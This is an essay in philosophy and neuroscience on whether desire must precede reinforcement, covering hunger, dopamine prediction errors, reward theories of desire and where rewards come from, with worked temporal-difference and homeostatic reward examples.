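Butlin argued in 2017 that hunger is not a desire, partly on the basis of incentive learning. If a rat knows that pressing brings pellets, a stronger desire for pellets should make it press more. But becoming hungry doesn't make a rat press more if it has eaten those pellets only when full. On Butlin's view, hunger is a drive that changes what the animal finds rewarding, and the animal's desires change only as it experiences those rewards.

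Matthen holds that hunger is a pure and underived desire to eat. By "pure" he means that it isn't mixed with another kind of mental state, such as a sensation in the stomach. Dretske meant something else by the word. Matthen uses one definition on which a desire for an outcome is a state that by itself gives someone a reason to bring the outcome about. He adapts a second from Schroeder, on which the desire is a state that makes actions rewarding when they lead to the outcome, so that the creature learns to do them when it is in that state.

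Matthen thinks hunger fits both definitions. A man who is hungry at one o'clock needs no further reason to eat. If he is engrossed in a difficult paper, he may not notice his hunger and so not eat. If he is due at a student's examination, he can put off lunch without much trouble. Hunger therefore doesn't work like a habit or a compulsion. It also makes food rewarding. Someone who is hungry in a strange city and finds something delicious down an obscure street will be more likely to take that street the next time she is hungry there.

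Matthen thinks his disagreement with Butlin comes down to what makes a desire derived. He says we derive a desire when we reason our way to it from a more general one, and nobody reasons their way to being hungry. This is a good answer to Schroeder, who thought hunger derives from a standing desire to keep the body's energy level steady. It doesn't answer Butlin, who claims hunger affects action by a different route from desires, derived or not.

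Matthen's examples are also about adults who have eaten thousands of meals while hungry. If people have to learn what food is worth when they are hungry, these adults learned it long ago, and hunger would now motivate them just as he describes. Experimenters can control what a rat has eaten and how hungry it was at the time, so rats provide a better test of what hunger does before that learning.

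But the rat experiments don't settle the question in Butlin's favour. Even without incentive learning, hunger affects whether a rat goes to the food tray, and rats that needed salt went to the lever at once. Matthen could say that hunger is a desire to eat, which directly affects whether rats approach and eat food, and that they have to learn only which foods are worth working for. Butlin could reply that nibbling a metal lever doesn't produce salt, and that the pigeon went on pecking at its signal even though it lost food by doing so. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, neither animal was acting on a belief and a desire.

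Butlin better explains why a hungry rat doesn't press more for a food it has eaten only when full. Whether hunger is a desire when the food is right in front of the rat depends more on how desire is defined. Under Matthen's second definition, hunger is a desire because food rewards hungry animals, and no result about incentive learning could show otherwise.

The two views imply different things about whether wanting must precede reinforcement. If Butlin is right, a drive is enough for pellets to reinforce a hungry rat's pressing before the rat wants pellets or anything else, and the rat comes to want pellets by eating them while hungry. The causal form of the circularity worry then fails, at least for food.

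If Matthen is right, the hungry rat wants to eat before it gets its first pellet, so wanting precedes reinforcement by food. Reinforcement could still explain, without circularity, how the rat came to want these pellets and to press this lever for them, because its desire to eat would have come from evolution, not reinforcement. But then reinforcement could not be the source of all desires.

The salt experiment is a problem for that stronger claim whichever of them is right about hunger, if the rats' attraction to the lever counts as wanting. The rats were drawn to the lever before they had ever found such a salty solution pleasant, so past reinforcement by that solution can't explain the attraction. They had learned only that the lever came before salt, and a shortage of salt was enough to make the lever attractive.

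## 1997 to 2025: desire and the brain's reward signal

On Dretske's account, when a pellet arrives, something in the rat's brain has to strengthen the link between seeing the light and pressing the lever. Neuroscientists have had a good candidate since the 1990s, a brief change in the activity of neurons that release dopamine. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) proposed that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, roughly how much better or worse things turned out than expected from past experience. Timothy Schroeder, a former student of Dretske's, later built a theory of desire on this signal.

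### How credit passes from a pellet to a light

The proposal borrows an algorithm called temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The algorithm stores a value for each situation, which estimates all the reward still to come and gives later rewards less weight. After each step it calculates an error:

error = reward received + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

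Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The algorithm then adjusts the old situation's value to reduce the error, without waiting for the final outcome. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* compares this to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain and Tuesday's gives it 60%, a forecaster can conclude before Saturday that Monday's figure was too high.

Suppose a light comes on, then the rat hears a click, then it gets a pellet with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let each error change the old situation's value by half the error. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the situation before it stays at 0.

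| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error at the click | Error at the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, with no pellet | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial only the pellet produces an error, which raises the click's value from 0 to 0.5. On the second trial the click produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises the light's value to about 0.23. On the third trial the light produces an error too. Eventually the click has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9, and only the light, which comes on unexpectedly, still produces an error. The click and the light have acquired value, but the pellet is still the only source of reward. Haas makes the same distinction with coffee. Grinding the beans has a high value because it leads to coffee, but only drinking the coffee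 is rewarding.

### The evidence from dopamine neurons

Schultz had recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its usual rate exactly when the juice was due. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons behaved like this, and the pattern closely matches the one in the table.

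These neurons fired in similar bursts for a morsel of apple and a drop of juice, so their firing did not indicate which reward had arrived. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal guided only by such a signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. If the signal is part of what makes a state a desire, some other part of the brain must determine what the desire is for.

Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts food, it normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the second cue. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet,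 Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses a newer study confirming that dopamine produces learning through a prediction error and not simply by making the reward seem better.

Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, paired a smell with direct stimulation of the dopamine fibres in mice instead of a natural reward. They also activated neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine. According to Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, this made the dopamine neurons fire and then fall quiet, roughly subtracting what had just happened from what was happening now. The same happened in untrained mice, which suggests that the machinery for computing the error is in place before any learning.

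Other findings fit the theory less well. Dudhabhate and Costa report that some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and that dopamine contributes to learning that involves no reward at all. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave thirsty mice sugar water after a tone. Mice with one minute between trials needed about 94 trials to learn to lick at the tone, while mice with ten minutes between trials needed about nine, so both groups took about the same total time. Standard versions of the theory don't predict this, because they treat the amount learned per trial as a setting that researchers can choose freely. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which each reward makes the brain look back for what came before it. Schroeder's theory could probably accommodate this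 model, since learning in it also begins with rewards.

A more awkward result for him comes from Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. Their mice heard a burst of tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether most of the tones were low or high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. Unusually large or small rewards did not significantly change this response. The response shrank as the mouse got used to making that movement after that sound, and grew again when white noise replaced the sound. Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that this dopamine signals an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse does and what it was predicted to do in that situation.

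When researchers triggered extra dopamine there as a mouse made one of the choices, the mouse gradually became more likely to choose that side after the sounds. But mice didn't come to prefer a place where they received the same stimulation, so the stimulation doesn't seem to have been rewarding. In a computer model, action prediction errors couldn't teach the task alone, because they only strengthen whatever the animal already tends to do. Together with reward prediction errors, they sped up learning and preserved what had been learned. This may explain why habits can persist after the outcome loses value.

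Strictly speaking, this isn't reinforcement, because making the movement, rather than its consequences, makes it more likely to be repeated. It also means a theory of desire can't count everything that drives dopamine-based learning as desired. A mouse's turn to the left drives such learning, but we have no reason to think the mouse wants to turn left for its own sake.

### Schroeder's reversal of Dretske

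Schroeder first set out his theory in 2004 and developed it with the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, quotes their later formula that to desire P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward". They use "reward" to mean whatever triggers the kind of learning that prediction errors drive. So someone desires P if representing P as true contributes reward to the calculation of prediction errors.

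In their example, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he steps back to match her step. If seeing her smile makes his brain release a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward, and he becomes more likely to step back at that point in future. He presumably wants her approval for its own sake, and her smile is an instance of it. The desire is the standing connection between his representation of her approval and the learning signal. Juan keeps this desire while he is asleep, just as a lamp stays wired to its switch while it is off.

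Arpaly and Schroeder reached this view by asking what in the brain normally causes the things people associate with desire, such as action, pleasure and attention. They think the reward system does, and they identify desires with states of that system rather than with its effects. Pober notes that this handles the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If desires are dispositions to act, he wants the radios to be on, but on the reward theory he doesn't, unless a radio's being on also drives this kind of learning in him.

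The theory also allows a desire to stay equally strong while its effects vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who does less for a child when sleepy or in low spirits, but doesn't seem to want the child's welfare any less. If a desire's strength is how much its satisfaction would contribute to learning, that strength needn't change with mood.

Dretske used reinforcement to try to explain how desires move the body, such as how the rat's hunger moves its paw. Schroeder defines desire by its effect on learning, and holds that desires usually cause movement but don't have to. On his view, a creature that couldn't move or feel could want sunny days if representing a sunny day drove the right kind of learning. The encyclopedia concedes that this is hard to accept. Schroeder can reply that the familiar signs of a thing needn't be essential to it, just as water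 can exist where nobody can drink it. But we have much less experience of desires without their usual effects than of water that nobody can drink, so it is harder to be confident that the creature has a desire.

Schroeder's other change to Dretske's theory is more clearly an improvement. On Dretske's account, a rat can want food without representing it, but it can only want outcomes that could reinforce its behaviour. On Schroeder's account, people can want anything they can represent. A woman who wants to be cremated will never experience her cremation, but the thought that she has now arranged it could drive learning today. A representation of Jocasta as a bride could drive learning in Oedipus when a representation of her as his mother would not. However, Schroeder's account needs a theory of what representations are about, which brings back the difficulty of saying whether C represents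 the light, the switch or the food.

### What happens to the circularity worry

Schroeder largely accepts the causal form of the worry. On his theory, an outcome normally rewards a creature only if the creature already desires it. The theory isn't circular, because he doesn't use reinforcement to explain where desires come from. It is also informative to say that food reinforced the rat's pressing because the rat wanted food. This means that a representation of food set off the learning signal, a claim that could have been false.

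Campbell and colleagues stimulated dopamine fibres directly, so no representation of an outcome was needed to set off the reward signal. The electric current in Olds and Milner's experiment may have worked similarly. If so, Schroeder's theory doesn't imply that their rats wanted the current before they had felt it, as Dretske's definition seemed to. But then the rats' behaviour was reinforced without a prior desire for the current, so reinforcement doesn't always require desire, even on a theory that defines desire by its role in learning.

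Temporal-difference learning doesn't explain why some representations supply reward and others don't. In the worked example, the click acquires a value of 1 but never supplies reward, so its value would fall back to 0 if the pellets stopped coming. Similarly, the algorithm could explain why Ben values a good seat at the arena, if it helps him see the Blue Jackets win, but not why their wins are rewarding in the first place. Natural selection may have made sweetness rewarding, but Ben's interest in hockey needs some other explanation.

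The theory does give a way to address the content form of the worry. Pober points out that the monkeys' neurons fired when the juice arrived, not when the monkeys drank it. The arrival probably already predicted drinking, just as a banana's yellow skin comes to predict its taste. An experimenter could test this by repeatedly presenting the arrival without the drink. The arrival should lose its power if it was only a predictor and keep it if it was rewarding in itself. Sweetness passed a test of this kind when Sheffield and Roby's rats kept running for saccharin, though it gave them no nourishment. The test can't easily separate outcomes that are impossible to present apart, but we can learn more from it than from a record of the animal's past rewards.

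### Do we want what we will find rewarding?

In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) want philosophers to re-examine certain dogmas, including the idea that the reward system is the key to desire. Pober accepts this idea but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the system when they identified desires with what determines the reward an animal receives. He identifies desires with what determines the reward the animal expects.

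He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frogs' legs but tries some to be polite and loves them. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, she seems to have wanted them all along. He also imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later Homer buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. On their theory, he seems not to have wanted it.

Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge had always wanted a certain taste but didn't know that frogs' legs had it. They could say that Homer also wanted a taste, and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. These descriptions are reasonable and explain why Homer bought the bar. Pober grants that they are possible but thinks they leave out the desires we would naturally attribute to Marge and Homer.

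Pober's main argument is that desires are supposed to cause people to go and get things, but the brain registers a received reward only once they have got them. Expected reward rises beforehand, so he concludes that it must be the desire. The timing shows that expectations are closer to action, but not that they are the desires. The connection that makes a taste rewarding exists before Homer buys anything. It shaped his expectations in the past, so it can help explain his purchase even though it produces no burst of activity at the time.

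Arpaly and Schroeder had also rejected a view like Pober's because expectations can be false, whereas desires can only be unsatisfied. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ only in what we should do when the world doesn't match it. This is a good reply about content, but it doesn't show whether the brain uses an expectation of reward the way we use desires.

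Pober's version has its own problem with Homer's case, which was meant to support it. In his final formula, to desire something is to expect it, through the reward system, to be rewarding, which fits Homer well. But Pober also identifies the desire with a readiness to respond to cues for something directly rewarding, and the bar no longer rewards Homer. So Homer has the desire under the first part of the definition but not under the second.

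Butlin objects that the reward theory merges desires with drives, since hunger can make food more rewarding without immediately making rats press a lever more for it. Schroeder can reply that the rats' desire grew immediately but their expectations took time to catch up. This fits his view that desires cause action only contingently, but it means that a change in desire doesn't explain what the rats did. Pober's version handles this case better, because expected reward changes with experience, as the rats' pressing did.

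### Wanting, liking and pleasure

A desire usually comes with an urge to get something and some pleasure in getting it. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach call the urge "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", and they have found that different parts of the brain produce them. *Liking versus Wanting* reports that stimulating one area makes an animal show more pleasure at its food, as measured by a lip-smacking response that rats share with human babies, but doesn't make it eat more. Stimulating another area makes it eat more vigorously and work harder for food without increasing lip-smacking.

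People with electrodes near the striatum have behaved much like Olds and Milner's rats. They pressed a button almost continually but showed little sign of enjoyment and mainly reported an urge to press it again. So the rats may not have liked the current much either.

Some addicts feel a powerful urge for a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. The urge is more than a habit, because an addict who can't inject the drug will snort it instead, and may make elaborate plans to get it. Arpaly and Schroeder think that addiction inflates the reward the brain expects from the drug. They think the addict wants the drug, but less than his behaviour suggests. They also hold that people are to blame only for what their desires make them do, so they conclude that he is less to blame. On Pober's version the inflated expectation is the desire, so this argument fails. Berridge doesn't think that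 the brain areas involved compute expected and received reward, so both sides are reinterpreting his findings.

People normally explain an addict's flexible planning by desire, but Arpaly and Schroeder have to say that much of it comes from something else. This seems to me a real drawback of defining desire by learning.

The gap between wanting and liking is also relevant to whether desire depends on pleasure. Schroeder thinks pleasure is one of the reward system's effects. The encyclopedia cites evidence that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through this system and that rats without it can still enjoy tastes. This evidence counts against identifying pleasure with the system's activity, but it doesn't show that desire can be explained without pleasure.

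Carruthers argues that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation. When someone considers getting a drink, their brain responds to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure, and that pleasure becomes part of how they represent it. He thinks pleasure represents adaptive value, though not as adaptive value. On this view a desire can be mistaken, as when something harmful seems attractive, whereas the usual view is that desires can't be true or false. He also rejects the common theory that pleasure is a kind of desire, since someone can enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting the enjoyment to continue or wanting another such job.

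If he is right about that, pleasure can come before desire. Marge enjoyed her first mouthful, which made her more likely to order frogs' legs again, and she came to want them only after that. Her enjoyment could reinforce her behaviour without any earlier desire for frogs' legs or their taste. This is a more natural account of her than Schroeder's, and it avoids the causal form of the worry. It leaves open why the taste pleased her, which Carruthers would explain by what was good for her ancestors.

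The addict is harder for Carruthers to explain. He says that desires also include an automatic urge to act, which could explain why the addict reaches for a drug in front of him, but less easily explains a day spent planning how to get one. *Liking versus Wanting* proposes that the reward system can create a goal directly, without any pleasure at the thought of achieving it. That would explain the planning, but it would also mean that people can pursue something for its own sake without desiring it in Carruthers's sense.

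He also allows pleasure to be unconscious, and gives as an example the signals the gut sends to the brain about sugar and fat. This would cover Holman's rats, which came to prefer a flavour paired with food infused into their stomachs. But if a gut signal counts as pleasure whether or not the rat feels anything, it is hard to see how this pleasure differs from Schroeder's reward signal.

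## 2009 to 2026: where rewards come from

In the worked example of temporal-difference learning, a pellet gave a reward of 1, and the algorithm used that number to calculate what the click and the light were worth. Nothing in the algorithm explains why the pellet's reward was 1. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that such algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the rewards.

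If the pellet is rewarding only because the rat already wants it, the causal form of the circularity worry is correct. Researchers have looked for the source of reward in natural selection, in the body's needs and in goals the creature already has. Only the last of these supports the worry.

### Rewards that evolve

Singh and colleagues think the usual diagrams of reinforcement learning, which show reward reaching the learner from outside, are misleading about animals. A rat's food pellet comes from outside, but a mechanism inside the rat, presumably built by natural selection, turns it into a reward signal. They therefore looked for the reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation, that would make a given kind of learner fittest on average across the environments it might be born into.

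In one of their simulations, an agent lives on a grid of 36 squares. One corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners change from one life to the next. The agent gains a point of fitness for every time step on which it isn't hungry, and hunger returns one step after it eats. Drinking earns no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so it has to keep walking between the two corners.

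Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agents were nearly always hungry, so the top row matters most. It penalises thirst by 0.04, although thirst itself doesn't reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the ones based on fitness alone penalised thirst, and the penalty had to be about the right size. When relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents drank so often that they ate too little. Agents that got a reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else did very badly. Singh and colleagues presume that these agents explored too little because they lacked the small penalties that make actions an agent has already tried look worse than ones it hasn't.

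Water was equally useful in every life, so its usefulness could become part of the reward function, but each agent had to learn where the water was.

Another of their simulations produced something like curiosity. Food was in two boxes, and it escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised a hungry agent less when a box was half open than when it wasn't. Agents with this function learned to open boxes before there was anything to eat, while agents whose rewards depended only on fitness had to start learning when food appeared.

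This could explain why Meehl's rats pressed a lever to turn off a light. If making things happen was usually useful to their ancestors, selection could have made it rewarding. Testing this explanation would take evidence other than the lever pressing itself. Singh and colleagues had such evidence for their agents because they could compare each reward function with thousands of others.

The simulations also separate what selection favours from what rewards the agent. Water contributes to fitness only by allowing the agent to eat. But in a world without food, an agent with the best reward function would still learn to stay by the water and drink, since a reward of −0.01 is better than −0.05. The agent wants relief from thirst for its own sake if its goal is what rewards it, but it wants food if its goal is what selection favoured.

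Singh and colleagues cite a 1991 forerunner by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which simulated agents inherited a way of evaluating situations and learned from changes in their own evaluations. The evaluation that evolved was closer to the learned value of the click than to the reward from the pellet.

A critic could object that Singh and colleagues decided what counted as fitness and did the selecting themselves. Later simulations avoid this. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit their parents' reward functions with random changes, reproduce, and die of hunger or old age, so no central procedure selects which agents reproduce. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a simulated population whose reward functions changed without outside intervention, so that its members gave up a harmful behaviour they had at first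 found rewarding. These simulations support Dennett's speculation that food could come to reinforce behaviour in creatures whose ancestors never wanted it.

### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's idea that food reinforces by reducing a need, and combined it with modern learning algorithms. They assume that the body has a set point, an ideal level for a quantity such as glucose. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it brings the body closer to the set point:

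reward = distance from set point before − distance from set point after

Suppose the set point is 100 and a pellet adds 5. If the rat eats the pellet at level 80, its distance from the set point falls from 20 to 15, so the reward is 5. If it eats the pellet at 98, it ends up at 103, so the distance rises from 2 to 3 and the reward is −1. A pellet that reinforces pressing in a hungry rat would therefore slightly punish pressing in a nearly full one. The model thus quantifies what Dretske called receptivity.

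In this simple version, a pellet is worth 5 at level 80 and also at level 50, although hungrier rats will work harder for food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a curved measure of distance. They raise the shortfall in each quantity to the power *n*, add the results and take the *m*th root, where *n* is greater than *m* and both are greater than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the same pellet has these values:

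| Energy level | Shortfall of water | Reward from the pellet |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 400 − 225 = 175 |
| 90 | 0 | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| 98 | 0 | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| 80 | 20 | 566 − 459 = 107 |

Food is now worth more to a hungrier rat, and less to a rat that is also thirsty. This fits evidence that one need can suppress interest in what would satisfy another. For example, animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

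A rat can't get more reward by starving itself before it eats. In the simple version, a rat that let its level fall from 80 to 60 and then ate its way up to 100 would lose 20 and gain 40, for a total of 20. A rat that went straight from 80 to 100 would get the same total. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, the detour yields −20 + 0.9 × 40 = 16, which is less than the 20 from eating right away. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, in general, an animal that discounts later rewards and maximizes its reward also minimizes its discounted distance from the set point.

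Saccharin was a problem for Hull because it relieves no need. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much good a food will do before it is digested, and that it overestimates saccharin. They also cite a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it to the stomach. It took the same amount of water to satisfy them by either route.

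This reply is incomplete. If the brain corrected its estimates by experience, saccharin should gradually have stopped being rewarding to rats, but it didn't. Yet Holman's rats did learn from food that went straight to their stomachs. So some estimates seem to be inborn and resistant to correction, while others depend on what happens in the gut. The model allows for both but doesn't predict which foods will fall into which group.

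Dopamine responses also suggest that reward depends on need. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) discusses an experiment by Cone and colleagues in which a cue came before an infusion of salt. The dopamine response moved from the salt to the cue only in animals that were short of salt in both training and the test. Animals that had enough salt in training but were short of it in the test responded to the salt itself, as if they had learned nothing. Animals that had enough salt in the test responded to neither, whether or not they had been short of it in training. If salt always supplied the same reward, all four groups should have responded alike.

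Van Swieten and Bogacz's model reproduces this pattern by valuing an outcome at roughly its size multiplied by the animal's shortfall. But Robinson and Berridge's rats also had enough salt during training, and they approached the salt lever as soon as they were short of salt. Either the two procedures differ in some important way, or this dopamine response didn't draw the rats to the lever.

Keramati and Gutkin wanted to say that animals seek reward without circularly defining reward as whatever animals seek. They defined reward in terms of bodily states such as glucose level, which an experimenter can measure without knowing what the animal seeks, so their definition doesn't presuppose a desire.

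One could object that the set point is itself a goal. But according to a rival theory, the body may contain no target, and a quantity such as weight just settles where opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because one can always write an equation in which the settling point serves as the set point. They may be right, but the equivalence makes the set point look less like a goal. One could write a similar equation for a lake, whose surface settles where inflow balances outflow without the lake wanting to be at that level.

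Unlike the lake's regulation, a rat's regulation of its energy was shaped by natural selection, so it has a function and can fail to perform it. If this gives the set point any content, the content is something like "energy at 100". A desire for pellets has a different content, because sugar solution could restore the rat's energy just as well, and the rats in the devaluation experiments distinguished between foods. A set point can therefore help to explain why pellets reinforce a rat's behaviour without being a desire for pellets, much as Butlin says of hunger.

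Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model covers only rewards that correspond to a quantity the body regulates. They don't know how to extend it to the rewards of company or novelty.

### Goals that make images rewarding

Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* extends the idea of a set point to human ambitions. A video game gives a learning program points, but nature provides no equivalent. The brain receives the taste of an apple as a sensation and has to work out its value. Value depends on more than hunger, since a committed vegetarian may see little of it in a hamburger however hungry she is.

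They propose that people acquire set points for things like financial security, moral worth and health, and that value is progress towards these desired states. A student who has decided to become a lawyer finds a good exam result rewarding because it brings her closer to being one. Randall O'Reilly and colleagues had earlier proposed in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) that goals are in place from the start, rather than arising in reaction to the environment.

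In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. When choosing between offers, participants weighed the size of the offers and the current imbalance in the zoo about equally. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals.

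The choices are weak evidence for the theory, because the payment rule favoured balance, so someone who cared only about money would have chosen similarly. The brain activity is better evidence because it didn't simply track earnings. But Juechems and Summerfield concede that both animals were ultimately worth money, which limits the experiment.

Juechems and Summerfield also see that their proposal may be circular. In reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they expect. If reward is progress towards a goal, it can't also explain why they have the goal. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that some goals are means to satisfying simpler needs and that people pick up others from friends or advertising, but they admit they don't know how people set their goals.

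McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, tested whether having a goal can turn an arbitrary outcome into a reward. People in learning experiments usually work for points or money, which they have valued for years. Participants in this study also learned from abstract fractal images that they saw only once, where the experimenters had made getting the right image the goal. The images worked as substitutes for rewards, and brain scans showed reliable reward-like signals in circuits that involve dopamine.

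Someone who has seen an image only once can't have learned to value it by repeatedly getting food or money after it, and people can't have evolved to find that particular image rewarding. The obvious explanation is that participants found it rewarding because they were trying to get it. An earlier version of the study, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, reports that the people who learned best from goals also tended to do better on a separate test of executive function, the abilities people use to keep an aim in mind and act on it. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* treats outcomes that are rewarding because they are goals as a third class of reward, alongside those that meet bodily needs and those, like money, that people have learned to associate with meeting them.

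This is the strongest evidence in humans for the circularity worry, because the participants had the goal before the image could reinforce anything. It is also awkward for Dretske. The participants were receptive to the image only because of what they believed about the task, so receptivity to an outcome doesn't show that a desire for it is pure.

The experiment shows that a goal can make an outcome reinforcing, but it doesn't show that every reinforcer needs a goal. The participants presumably wanted the image because they wanted to do the task well, and earlier reinforcement, such as praise at school, may have produced that desire.

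We can also infer little about simpler animals from this result. McDougle and colleagues found signs that the prefrontal cortex shapes the reward response, and the participants had to understand what the experimenters wanted. Experimenters can't tell a rat that a picture is its goal for the next few seconds. They could train it to treat a cue as an instruction, but they would probably have to use food, and the picture might then be rewarding only because it signalled food. When experimenters stimulate dopamine fibres directly, as Campbell and colleagues did in mice, a prior goal has no obvious role.

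### Can a goal explain both the description and the reward?

In most learning models, an agent first describes its situation and then assigns a reward to it. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that the description and the valuation emerge together from a goal. They define a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. The agent treats patterns as the same state if they rank equally under its goal.

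Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, you have a reason to distinguish between the routes, so those that pass the café belong to one state and the rest to another.

Dretske's account has the reverse order. C indicates the light before the rat has any reason to care about it, and food then gives C control of the lever. Tolman and Honzik's rats also seem to have learned the layout of a maze before food gave them a reason to distinguish between its turns. Amir and colleagues could say that these rats already had some other goal, such as exploring, but they would need separate evidence for that.

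Amir and colleagues recognise that explaining goals by value leads to a "vicious circularity". If goals determine what an agent values, its values can't explain how it got its goals. Adding preferences about which preferences to have only raises the question of where those came from. They propose selecting goals partly by whether the agent could learn to reach all the states the goal distinguishes, given limits on how much it can change its behaviour at each step. At the start of a chess game, for instance, checkmate is too distant to guide a player's moves, so controlling the centre is a more useful goal.

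This helps explain why an agent would choose one subgoal over another, but not why it has any goal at all. An agent that was indifferent between all experiences would have only one state and would always be in it, so it would pass the test perfectly. To avoid this, the agent needs some reason to distinguish between experiences, and many different goals would supply one. Amir and colleagues' procedure also starts with the agent's current goal and adds intermediate states to it, so it revises a goal the agent already has.

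Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, ask instead what a reward means. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best for it. They compare rewards to the words and grammar of a language. The rewards express a ranking of policies, which are ways of behaving across all situations.

Some goals can't be expressed in the simplest language of this kind, in which the reward depends only on the present situation and action. Suppose a rat alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and its goal is to use the same lever in both. In the second room, pressing left must earn more than pressing right if the rat pressed left in the first room, and less if it pressed right. Fixed rewards for the second room's levers can't satisfy both conditions, but rewards that depended on the rat's previous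 press could.

A badly chosen reward can also express the wrong goal. Abel and Ho describe a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best policy is to slow down and then improve, over and over. Keramati and Gutkin's model likewise penalises a rat for moving away from its set point.

Even if a reward gets its meaning from a ranking of policies, the agent doesn't need to have that ranking first. Singh and colleagues' agents start with four reward values for hunger and thirst, and don't know how to get food or water. Those values already make some policies better than others, but no agent has to represent the ranking or want anything because of it. Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory should start from rewards or from preferences.

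Their account doesn't fully solve the content form of the worry either, because a ranking of policies can't distinguish taste from calories if every policy that gives a rat either one gives it both.

### Where the regress stops

One of McDougle's participants wanted an image because she wanted to do well, and perhaps she wanted to do well because she liked approval. If we keep asking why, we may reach something she found rewarding as a baby, such as milk. Milk rewards a hungry baby because the baby is short of energy and natural selection shaped its nervous system to respond to milk, and neither of these causes is a desire.

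Schroeder would probably say that the baby does have a desire if a representation of milk's taste drives its learning. But there would still be no regress, because natural selection explains why the taste drives learning.

Ben's desire for the Blue Jackets to win is harder to trace back this way. A fractal image presumably stops mattering when the task ends, whereas Ben's desire has lasted without anyone telling him to have it. Suppose he first cheered for the team to please his father. The wins would then be like the click before the pellet, and lose their value once they stopped leading to his father's approval. If Ben still cares about the wins after that, either they bring him some other reward, such as a sense of belonging, or learning has made them rewarding in themselves. Singh and colleagues' agents couldn't change in this second way, because each kept the same reward function for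 life.

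## 2022 to 2026: artificial systems trained by reward

In an artificial system, a programmer writes the rule that assigns reward and, as Haas notes, uses reward to communicate what the system should achieve. It is hard to say whether a system trained this way has a goal of its own.

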